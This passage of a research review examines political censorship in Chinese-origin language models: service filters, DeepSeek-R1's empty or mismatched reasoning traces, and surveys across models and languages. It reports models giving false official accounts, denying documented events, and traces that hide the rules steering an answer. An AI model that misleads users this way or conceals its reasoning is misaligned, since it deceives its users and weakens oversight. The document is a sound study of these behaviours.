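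Ablove and colleagues counted the models' own canned refusals separately, because these arrive and finish like ordinary answers. There were only 57, and 36 came from DeepSeek-V3, the model behind DeepSeek's site in this test. All 36 used the stock sentence that Naseh and colleagues got from the downloaded R1, followed by the same line about being a helpful and harmless assistant. The match is good evidence that the sentence comes from DeepSeek's models and not from its website. The models refused less consistently than the input filters did. Questions that drew a canned refusal, such as one to DeepSeek about the Great Leap Forward, did so in about three of five attempts.

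The models may account for more of the censorship than the 57 refusals and 1,403 filter blocks indicate. The researchers noticed scripted answers but did not include them in the 57. In one of five attempts, Qwen described the removal of the foreign minister Qin Gang as a "normal cadre rotation", while the other four answers gave the reported reasons for his dismissal. Input filters also hide whatever the model would have written. DeepSeek's filter blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" every time in both Chinese scripts. A second restriction on this subject remained when Naseh and colleagues ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure service, away from DeepSeek's servers. Their 10,030 English prompts produced 48 canned refusals, most of them about Tiananmen.

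The filters also affect users outside China, although the Interim Measures cover only services for the mainland public. Ablove and colleagues encountered them from the United States. In earlier checks from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked questions at input just as consistently.

### QwQ-32B offline and on the web

Of the models behind these five services, only DeepSeek-V3 had public weights, so the traffic study could not compare most of them with an offline copy. Naseh and colleagues made that comparison for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They ran it locally on the 10,030 prompts that R1 had restricted. QwQ clearly refused 13 (about 0.13%), most of them about Tiananmen. On Alibaba's official website, the same model was "significantly stricter" and withheld answers to many prompts that the local copy had answered.

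Since the local copy answered, something in Alibaba's service was probably preventing those answers. But the paper has much less evidence about the website than about the local copy. It gives no refusal rate for the site, so the size of the difference is unknown, and it does not establish whether a filter blocked the prompts or hidden instructions made the model decline them.

The figure of 13 includes only refusals, so it would leave out any official statements from QwQ. Scripted answers of that kind made up 97% of R1's restricted responses to these prompts. Naseh and colleagues report that QwQ had no strong pattern of censorship, but they selected the prompts because R1 restricted them, so the set may have missed other subjects that were restricted in QwQ.

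QwQ's frank answers are a little surprising, because the Chinese standards apply to a model's output before any filtering. This may be because the prompts were in English, while a company preparing for a Chinese assessment would mostly train and test in Chinese. Another possibility is that Alibaba submitted a different model for the assessment.

### Errors from the programming interface

Customers who use a model through an API may see a filter only as an error message. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models through OpenRouter, in Traditional Chinese and in English. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned HTTP error 400, a general code for a request that a server will not process, for several questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?" It answered others by saying that Taiwan is "an inalienable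 part of China". Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, concludes that a filter on the server blocked the questions that returned errors before they reached the model.

The error code alone is weak evidence. Qwen Cloud's *API error code reference*, from the service that hosts Alibaba's models, lists moderation as one of many causes of errors, along with badly formed requests and text that is too long. But a question about Taiwan's National Day is short, and other questions in the same format got through. Ablove and colleagues also found that Qwen's website rejected sensitive questions with the same code and a label marking the input as having failed an inspection. Together, these findings make a filter by far the most likely explanation. Ko acknowledges that OpenRouter could have added its own filter, but OpenRouter has no obvious reason to block a question about Taiwan's National Day.

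Alibaba has not released Qwen3 Max's weights, so outsiders cannot test whether the model would also have refused these questions. The model's other answers suggest that it would have given the official position instead.

An app can also make a moderation error look like a refusal from the model. Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* advises developers to catch moderation errors and "respond gracefully". If a developer turns the error into a polite apology, the app's users will see what looks like a canned refusal, and only someone with access to the raw response could tell the difference.

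### Changes that outsiders cannot see

Comparing deployments works only if the same name refers to the same model everywhere. Ko warns that hosts may run different versions, add different system prompts or compress the weights by storing them less precisely, any of which could change an answer even without a filter. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *qwen-max* describes that model as "upgraded on a rolling basis" and directs customers who need a fixed version to dated snapshots. Two tests of "qwen-max" a few months apart may therefore involve different weights.

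Changing the system prompt alone can have a large effect. xAI's grok-4-fast-reasoning scored 77.5% on SpeechMap, an open project that measures how readily models help with controversial speech. After xAI changed the system prompt it adds to users' requests and asked for a retest, the model scored 94.1%. The version without reasoning rose from 77.9% to 97.9%. xAI had explained the cause to SpeechMap, but anyone else who noticed the change might well have assumed that the company had retrained the model.

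The services that Ablove and colleagues studied were also changing. Baidu-Chat began to offer DeepSeek's models, and Alibaba, which had offered Qwen only through a business console, opened a public site for it. The shares in the table describe one week in March 2025, and the companies may have changed their filters many times since. Offline tests are easier to trust in this respect, because a downloaded file stays the same and other researchers can repeat the test on it.

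But an offline test cannot show which training method taught R1 to refuse. Only the software around the weights differs between the deployments being compared, so the result would be the same for any method.

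## Comparisons of the visible reasoning with the final answer

R1 prints a reasoning trace before its final answer, so researchers can compare the two. On political questions in English, the trace is usually empty. In other cases, R1 writes a full trace but then gives an answer that omits facts that appear in the trace, or declines a task it had planned there. The empty traces and these mismatches may have different causes, and the evidence for the empty traces is much stronger.

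### Ten thousand empty traces

The largest collection of R1's restricted responses comes from Naseh and colleagues. They began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, a news site that monitors Chinese censorship, had archived. From these they drew up 96 categories of sensitive subject. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions on these subjects, and found many more in about 85 million Twitter posts and about 85 million Reddit posts. They wanted prompts that R1 restricts for political reasons, not ones that any cautious model would decline, so they discarded every prompt that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe. They then gave the rest to R1 and kept the 10,030 English prompts it restricted.

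R1 gave a scripted answer to 97.3% of these and refused 2.7%, or roughly 270. The trace was empty in both groups, partly because the researchers counted a response as restricted only if it had no reasoning. That definition would have excluded R1's response about the 2008 earthquake, which included a disputed death toll in the trace and praise for the relief effort in the answer. The researchers write that R1 typically reasoned and answered coherently in all other cases, but they don't count the exceptions.

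The collection also leaves out every prompt that R1 answered, so by itself it doesn't show how often R1 restricts prompts. Other figures in the paper help. GPT-4o originally wrote 1,164 questions, and about 1,030 of them are in the collection (10.3% of it), so R1 restricted at least 88% of them. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 restricted all 30 in 66 categories, and more than 90% in 86. It restricted the fewest questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine, where it answered 10 of the 30.

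GPT-4o then translated the 10,030 prompts into three other languages, and GPT-4.1 classified R1's responses:

| Language | Restricted | Scripted, among those restricted | Refused, among those restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) | 97.30% | 2.70% |
| Chinese | 99.57% | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| Korean | 81.34% | 100% | 0% |
| Farsi | 61.16% | 99.92% | 0.08% |

Some prompts may be in the English collection only because R1 happened to restrict them on one attempt, and R1 would tend not to restrict those on a second attempt in any language. This effect seems small, judging by the Chinese rate, which it would also have lowered. R1's restriction therefore seems weaker in Korean and Farsi.

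The number of canned refusals fell from about 270 to two in Chinese. The Chinese standard limits refusals but not scripted answers, so a company preparing for a test in Chinese would have reason to replace refusals with scripts. This explanation is only a guess based on one experiment with machine-translated prompts.

### Empty traces in distilled models

Cyberey and Evans measured skipped reasoning directly in the 1.5-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They gave each model 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, most of them from Webster's set. Software checked whether the trace was empty and searched the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot".

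The 32-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning on 74.8% of the sensitive prompts and refused 43.6% of them. It did both on 41.6%. Converted to numbers of prompts, these percentages give the following table:

| | Refused | Did not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped reasoning | 605 | 483 | 1,088 |
| Wrote some reasoning | 29 | 338 | 367 |
| Total | 634 | 821 | 1,455 |

About 95% of the refusals (605 of 634) came without reasoning, but only 56% of the responses without reasoning were refusals. Judging by the paper's examples, many of the others were scripted answers. When the model did reason, it refused only 8% of the time, though the prompts it reasoned about may have been milder. The two smaller models show the same pattern, with 97% and 99% of their refusals coming without reasoning.

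The same model refused 25.7% of harmful requests but skipped its reasoning on only 2.9% of them, so about nine in ten of its safety refusals followed a written trace. Skipped reasoning therefore marks political subjects rather than refusals in general. One of the exceptions supports this, because the 7-billion-parameter model, when asked how to change someone's beliefs by brainwashing, skipped its reasoning and wrote about China's "core socialist values".

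The topic of the prompt also affected what the models wrote after an empty reasoning trace. They skipped their reasoning and refused on every prompt about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and on 95% of prompts about the Cultural Revolution. On 95% of prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty, they also skipped their reasoning, but their responses contained no refusal phrase.

The count of empty traces is more reliable than the count of refusals because checking for an empty trace takes no judgement. Searching for refusal phrases can misclassify an answer that apologises and then helps, and it misses scripted answers. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that changed the subject, left out information or repeated official narratives without any refusal phrase, and it uses another language model to judge answers instead of searching for phrases.

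*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* reports a similar link in the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled into Meta's Llama. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and other responses, 96% of the refusals had an empty trace, but only 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. The rest included official statements and short answers to harmless requests.

### A conflict over the same models

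Naseh and colleagues tested six distilled models, including the three that Cyberey and Evans used, and found almost no restriction. The 32-billion-parameter model restricted 0.30% of their 10,030 prompts, or about 30, and no other model had a higher rate. (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* mistakenly attributes the high rates that Naseh and colleagues found for the full R1 to the distilled models.) Both teams used the same temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and the gap between their results is too wide to be due to chance.

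The studies used different prompts, but this probably doesn't explain their different results. Webster's set contains many harmful requests with a Chinese setting, which Naseh and colleagues filtered out of their own. But harmful requests seldom led to an empty trace, so they can't account for a 74.8% rate of empty traces. Most of the prompts in Naseh and colleagues' larger collection are social media posts, which are longer and less direct than typical test questions, but about 1,030 are short questions written by GPT-4o. If the 32-billion-parameter model had skipped its reasoning and refused these as often as it did Cyberey and Evans's prompts, there would have been about 430 such refusals, but Naseh and colleagues recorded none.

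Different definitions don't solve the problem either. The teams might disagree about whether a bland statement on Taiwan is a script, but a stock refusal after an empty trace would count as restricted under both methods.

The input format is a more likely explanation. In Cyberey and Evans's test, the input ended with the opening think marker, so the model generated the next token. They found that this token largely determines what follows. After a single line break the model reasons, and after a double one it closes the markers without reasoning. DeepSeek advises people to make R1 models begin every response with reasoning because the models sometimes skip it. Software that follows this advice adds the single line break to the input, so the model doesn't generate the token that could lead it to skip reasoning.

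Naseh and colleagues do not say whether their software put the opening think marker in the input, but two details hint that it did. The one response they print from a distilled model has a closing think marker but no opening one, as expected if the opening marker was part of the input. About 23 of the roughly 30 restricted responses from the 32-billion-parameter model also had some reasoning in the trace, compared with only 29 of 634 refusals in Cyberey and Evans's test.

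Without an opening marker in the output, a program that searched for an empty pair of markers might also have missed some cases. That would be a simple counting error, but a classifier run on the answers should still have detected hundreds of refusals.

Evidence on the 70-billion-parameter Llama version is split in the same way. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, considered this model but dropped it because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. They suggest that distilling into an uncensored Llama model may have weakened the restriction. Yet *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found empty traces in the same model, and refusals on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party.

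If the format explains the conflict, the distilled models strongly tend to skip reasoning on Chinese politics but have little restriction left once they start to reason. Running both sets of prompts through one distilled model, with and without the added line break, would test this, but none of these papers reports doing so.

### On-topic traces with off-topic answers

For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, researchers at the University of Southern California compared R1's traces with its answers on 646 topics, also from China Digital Times. Using DeepSeek's official API in February and March 2025, they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. As a baseline, they added 20 unrelated topics, such as global warming and the Nord Stream pipeline leak.

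Twelve of the 646 requests produced neither a trace nor an answer. Four returned an error about risky content, the kind a service filter sends, and eight were blank. All the remaining traces contained at least one word of the topic. This is surprising, because when Naseh and colleagues used Chinese prompts, more than 99% of the traces were empty. The official interface may have forced R1 to start reasoning, or a request for comment may have a different effect from a direct question. The results therefore mostly describe what happens after R1 has begun to reason.

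Its simplest measure is a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words found in the answer) / (topic words found in the trace)

If the trace contains four words of the topic and the answer contains one of them, the score is 25. Seventy-two answers, about 11%, scored zero, while no baseline answers did. Most of these concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. The sensitive topics also scored lower than the baseline overall, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.029 for broad issues and 0.001 for specific events).

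The score measures whether an answer mentions the topic, not whether it is honest. An official statement that names a protest could score 100, and a frank account that uses a synonym could score zero. But the study's sample answers are plainly unrelated to the question, so in at least some of the 72 cases R1 did consider a subject in its trace and then avoid it in its answer.

The study's other comparison is much weaker. The researchers gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given, because they believed that R1 passes its trace to a base model that writes the answer. In fact, the same weights produce the trace and the answer, and V3 is a separate model with its own training and style. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "dimension" and "objective", which V3 could easily have added because it treated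 the trace as a text to evaluate. "Government" and "transparency" were also on the lists and are more suggestive, but the researchers did not correct for words that V3 would have added on harmless topics.

The study's method of comparing the two texts also has a problem. It weights each word by log(N / (1 + d)), where N is the number of texts and d is the number that contain the word. With two texts, a word that appears in only one of them gets a weight of log(2/2), which is zero. As written, the formula would give no weight to the omissions that the researchers were looking for. Their software may have used a different version, but without a correction the similarity scores are weak evidence.

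All the requests went through DeepSeek's own servers, so the study also cannot show whether the weights or the service caused the 72 off-topic answers.

### The plan for a Falun Gong website

CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, avoided the problem of DeepSeek's servers by testing the full R1 without any external filter. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is mainly about the quality of R1's code. The company gave R1 50 coding tasks and varied the system prompt to describe different clients, such as a bank in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It used 121 versions of the client and tried each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

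R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike reports that in the refused cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan in its trace, often with system requirements and pieces of code. In some traces, R1 noted that Falun Gong was sensitive and that helping might be against policy, then decided to focus on the technical work. After the closing think marker, R1 answered only "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." The company calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be in the weights.

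That conclusion is sound if the test was set up as described, because nothing outside the model could have replaced the answer. But the report quotes only one short passage from the traces and doesn't count how many refusals followed a full plan. It also gives no refusal rate for the Islamic State, another of the clients. A similar rate would suggest that R1 treats Falun Gong as a dangerous group, while a lower one would suggest that the refusal is specifically political. The refusal's wording suggests ordinary safety training, since it differs from the sentence R1 usually gives after an empty trace on Tiananmen. However, a distilled model also used this wording to decline a request to mock Xi Jinping.

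CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in showing that AI coding tools are risky. Its main finding is that R1 wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described the client as an industrial control system in Tibet. Another language model judged the code and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a small sample. These concerns don't undermine the findings about refusals, which are easy to recognise, but another group should repeat the test and publish the traces.

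### Traces that agree with a restricted answer

Some traces that contain sensitive facts also contain a decision to withhold them. Naseh and colleagues give an example from QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model that refused only 13 of their prompts. When they asked it to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, the trace covered the student protests, martial law, the army's intervention and the disputed number of deaths. It also included a statement that the model could not discuss politically sensitive subjects, followed by a plan to refuse politely. The final answer omitted the facts and gave the planned refusal.

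In other cases, the trace itself contains propaganda. Ko found that R1's traces on Taiwan included the claim that the island has belonged to China "since ancient times" and a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately. R1 got none of Ko's ten questions right in either language, while an earlier DeepSeek chat model without this kind of reasoning got five right in Chinese. Ko takes this as a sign that better reasoning came with more thorough censorship. But Ko compared only two models on ten questions, and the gap could equally come from a difference in training unrelated to reasoning.

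### Why the trace and the answer might disagree

A learned shortcut at the opening think marker best explains the empty traces. Once the model detects a restricted subject, it closes the markers and gives a stock response without writing out any facts. Cyberey and Evans restored the reasoning by steering the model, and Naseh and colleagues did so by changing the prompt. Fuller answers generally followed in both cases, so the shortcut helps keep the restriction in place.

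However, an empty trace rarely causes a refusal by itself. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* forced the 70-billion-parameter distilled model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and the model refused only three, including one about types of tea. Skipping the reasoning made the model slightly more likely to refuse, but refusal evidently depends on a sensitive subject as well.

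Other models can reason at length and still give restricted answers. Casademunt and colleagues found that turning reasoning on or off made no significant difference to the honesty of two Qwen3 models. They also tested three larger Chinese models with reasoning on, including R1-0528 (an updated R1), and all three scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. The researchers had picked questions that Qwen3 tended to answer falsely, so these scores exaggerate how often the models mislead people.

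The Falun Gong refusals require a mechanism that acts later, at the start of the answer. A model trained on many canned refusals may have learned to follow the closing think marker with "I'm sorry" whenever certain subjects are in the text, whatever the trace contains. This tendency was weak on Naseh and colleagues' prompts, where only about 2% of R1's answers were still restricted after they got it to reason. It would have to be much stronger to explain the refusals in CrowdStrike's test.

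There is evidence that a model's internal state can change abruptly at this point. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely the model was to refuse. They applied it to each token of the traces that reasoning models wrote in response to harmful requests. In several models with poor safety records, including two distilled from R1, the refusal score rose and stayed high through most of the trace, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the model complied. Models with better safety records showed little or no fall.

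This is the opposite of the Falun Gong case, where R1 planned to help and then refused, and the prompts here were not political. But it does make a late switch more plausible. A high probe score in the middle of a trace might mean only that the request was harmful, because the probe was trained to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary conversations. Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the trace short made the score fall less and refusals more common, so the reasoning itself seems to contribute to the switch.

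Rewarding only the final answer could produce such a habit, but DeepSeek also scored the trace for harmlessness. R1 could still have learned to refuse clients such as Falun Gong without learning to change the plan, because a safety scorer would find nothing to object to in a plan for their website.

The last possibility is that the trace never had much influence on the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this for safety refusals in four open-weight models, two of them distilled from R1. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. Each model wrote five traces for each prompt and five answers following each trace, and a grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

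In all four models, fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation among answers. If the trace had no influence, five answers that follow the same trace would vary as much as answers that follow different ones. If a prompt instead had two traces, one always followed by refusal and the other by compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 over all the answers but zero within each trace. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the trace was complete.

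The wording of a reasoning trace can influence the final answer, even apart from the argument it makes. In one of the distilled models, the first sentence of the trace often determined the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policy, the outcome developed more gradually.

The same experiment would work well for Falun Gong. Researchers could take one of R1's plans, keep it fixed and generate the answer many times. If R1 refused about 45% of the time after every plan, the standard deviation among answers generated from the same plan would be about 0.5, and the plan would not affect whether R1 refused. If some plans always led to code and others always to a refusal, something in the plan would determine the outcome, even if a human reader could not see it.

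### What a trace is evidence of

Many people read R1's trace as the model's real conclusion and the final answer as a censored version of it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* takes roughly this view when it contrasts what the model knows with what it "chooses to say". The view has some support, because detailed and correct facts in a trace come from the weights if neither the user nor a web search supplied them. The trace is therefore good evidence that the model has the information.

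The visible reasoning is weaker evidence of why the model refused. Rager and Bau showed that it changes easily with the opening words they supply. After one opening, R1 continued with an account of the Tiananmen protests. After another, it described a rule against sensitive subjects and listed seven of them, including Falun Gong and Taiwan's independence. The Chinese version of the same opening produced a list of general categories, such as misconduct by the Communist Party, with no specific events. These lists cannot all be copies of a single internal record. Rager and Bau caution that they don't understand the causal link between the lists and R1's behavior.

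The trace is better understood as another output that the model learned to write in training, and that then becomes part of the input for the answer. A trace can therefore repeat official claims about Taiwan, or be candid and still precede a refusal. Training could also change what the model discloses in its trace without changing its underlying behaviour.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) refers to numerous incidents in which developers accidentally put pressure on a model's written reasoning during training. One report it cites is OpenAI's May 2026 investigation into the effects of accidentally grading such reasoning. DeepSeek deliberately graded R1's reasoning when it scored the model's traces for harmlessness. R1 may still be following a political rule when its trace shows no sign of one.

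A model can do work before it answers even when its trace is empty. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models are becoming more capable without written reasoning. Even R1, an older model, has to process the whole question before it can close the think markers, and that processing leaves a record in the activations. The same researchers used such records to distinguish true from false political answers in several recent open-weight models, without relying on the written reasoning.

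## Surveys across models, languages and generations

Most of the evidence so far concerns DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it. Surveys that put the same political questions to many models, from China and elsewhere, show that Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics or slant their answers more often than other models do. They also show that changing only the country in a request can change the response. Alibaba's newest Qwen models rarely refuse, but they promote the official position more strongly than older ones. DeepSeek's newest models still refuse often, so not all Chinese developers are making this shift.

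### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They tested three Chinese models, BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, in 2023 and a fourth, DeepSeek, in 2025. The other five were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT. They asked most models every question in 100 separate conversations.

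Pan and Xu counted a response as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other five models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek failed this test about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance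 with the law". BaiChuan's rate of 8.3% was similar to that of the GPT models, but this isn't evidence of candour, because BaiChuan refused most questions and so had few chances to answer inaccurately.

Pan and Xu considered two explanations other than government rules. The first is that Chinese models learn from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped. If that fully explained the refusals, the models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models. The second is that Chinese developers have different customers or fewer resources. That should affect all subjects alike, but on 30 less sensitive topics the Chinese models refused far less and the gap with other models narrowed.

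The 30 topics are good evidence against a general weakness or caution. They are weaker evidence against an effect of the training data, because Pan and Xu chose them partly by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them. Chinese web pages therefore cover these topics, and a model could do better on them because it had more text to learn from. However, a gap in a model's knowledge should lead to wrong answers more than to refusals, and the two groups differed most in how often they refused.

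ChatGLM refused least of the four and was the only one based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. That fits the idea that the rules increased refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could explain the difference. They also caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the behaviour. The restrictions can affect topics well outside politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao.

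### The same request with a different country

Comparisons between countries depend heavily on which models represent each country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compared four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) with four American ones. It used 58 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election or suppressing an opposition, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests.

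That result could easily be due to chance. When the researchers assigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the eight models in all 70 possible ways, about 24% of the assignments gave a gap at least as wide (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap fell to −0.9 points. The requests are also a poor test of censorship, since a model with no political restrictions might well refuse to help rig an election.

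A second experiment avoided both problems by giving each model the same request and changing only the place. The researchers wrote requests on 18 policy topics, all for lawful, non-violent activities, and swapped the city names and the word for the government. A request about Beijing and Shanghai became one about Washington and Atlanta, or about the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven. Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, such as for a petition or a strike, and half asked for help with research or writing the user would do alone. In each half, some requests supported the government and some opposed it. Combining the 18 topics, three places, two types of task and two stances gave 216 requests per model, all in English.

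| Models | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Refused, fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight (one from each country) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

After statistical adjustment, the Chinese models were 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign country. Fictional towns had almost the same effect as foreign ones, so naming a place did not itself cause the refusals. In one pair of requests, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but refused the Chinese version and referred the user to official channels.

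Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors remove posts that could lead to collective action more readily than posts that only criticise the government. The experiment also tested for this pattern, and the Chinese models followed it. Organising raised their refusal rate by 27.1 points, from 32.6% for solitary work to 59.7%, while opposing the government raised it by only 15.0 points. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but 41.7% of requests for help with solitary criticism. When the activity was not political, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 points.

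American models also refused more when the request was about China, possibly because organising a protest there could endanger the user. Their other results fit that explanation. They refused almost no requests for solitary work, and organising raised their refusal rate by about 22 points when it was against the government but only 7 when it was in favour. Concern for the user explains the Chinese models' refusals less well. Organising raised their refusal rate by 30 points when it supported the government and 24 when it opposed it, and they also refused many requests for solitary criticism. They could usually tell solitary requests from organising ones. When researchers asked them to classify the requests, the three models that completed the task correctly labelled 95.2% of the solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone.

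The refusal counts are reliable. Two AI reviewers coded the responses, and they closely matched human coders on a sample of 480. But Liu and colleagues also counted a block by the company's content review as a refusal. Since Alibaba's interface rejects some political questions before the model receives them, the 86.1% figure probably includes refusals by service filters as well as by the models.

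### Chinese and English

A model that answers sensitive questions in English may refuse similar ones in Chinese. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on 32 sensitive prompts in English. The model answered all of them accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused prompts about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, although its English answers showed that it had the facts.

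Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found a similar effect in nine open-weight models that can read images. They showed the models photographs of sensitive subjects, such as the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, and asked for a description. In other trials, they named the subject in text without an image. Two other AI models judged whether each of the 21,708 responses promoted the Chinese government's account, for example by calling the tanks a "military parade". By the main judge's count, 16.0% of responses in Chinese did so, compared with 5.9% in English. The rate was higher in Chinese for every model, including the two non-Chinese models.

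The form of the restriction can also change with the language. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, organising had almost the same effect as in English (29.2 points), but the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models often avoided the request without refusing it, by sending the user to official channels or qualifying the answer so heavily that it was little help. They did this in 23% of political responses in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting these responses as refusals widened the gap again, though not to its size in English. R1 likewise gave almost no canned refusals in Naseh and colleagues' Chinese test, so counts of refusals alone will understate the restrictions in Chinese.

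Models from countries with no such rules also show the language effect. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, although the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. The most extreme example is a French model, Mistral Medium, which Mendès France (2026) asked about the detention camps in Xinjiang in *Europe, we have a problem*. In Chinese, 69 of its 70 answers denied that the camps existed, compared with none of its ten answers in French and English.

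Mistral is a French company, so a Chinese regulator's test is unlikely to explain this. The training text is a more likely explanation. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* analyzes 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of web pages. About 1.64% of them resembled Chinese state-coordinated media, and the share was far higher among documents that named political leaders and institutions.

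The American model Nemotron Cascade 2 repeated the Chinese Communist Party's line in 17% of its answers on a benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha, according to Jarvis AI's Czech report *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million training examples, which were written by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Those examples are only 0.04% of the data, and official phrasing in the pre-training text could have had the same effect. Retraining the model without them would show whether Aleph Alpha is right.

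Some of the language effect may arise because models treat a prompt in Chinese as a sign that the reader is in China and answer accordingly, rather than because of missing or slanted facts. When Ozerov told models that a company in the United States was using them, Chinese models generally became less favourable to China. Some models became more favourable when told the company was in mainland China.

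This limits what a survey can establish about causes. A denial that the camps exist reads the same whether the model learned it from web pages, post-training or another model's answers, and it doesn't show whether anyone at the company wanted that answer. Liu and colleagues give three possible reasons why the Chinese models also refuse solitary criticism: developers may be cautious because the rules are vague, ordinary safety training may have spread to political subjects, or the models may have learned from state media. Their experiment shows that the country named in the request changes the response, but it cannot distinguish between these reasons.

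### From eight prompts to thirty-two

Surveys can also go wrong because they use too few questions. Frank tested 46 models through OpenRouter, pairing each prompt about China with a similar one about another country. A prompt about Tiananmen Square, for example, had a counterpart about Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. Each model's score was the difference in how often it censored the two kinds of prompt. With only eight pairs, the results suggested that many models treated China differently, and that some censored the Western prompts more. Frank then repeated the test with 32 pairs:

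| Model | Score with 8 pairs | Score with 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu's Ernie | −50 | +74 |

With eight pairs, one changed response moves the score by 12.5 points. Frank attributes the swings to this noise, but they look too large for that. If Kimi K2's real score were about 9, eight random pairs would give +88 less than once in a thousand tries, and several other models changed almost as much. The first eight prompts may have been unusual, or failed requests may have distorted the results. MiniMax's score of +61 is not a multiple of 12.5, so at least one of its responses was probably missing. Even in the larger test, eight of the 46 models returned too many errors to score.

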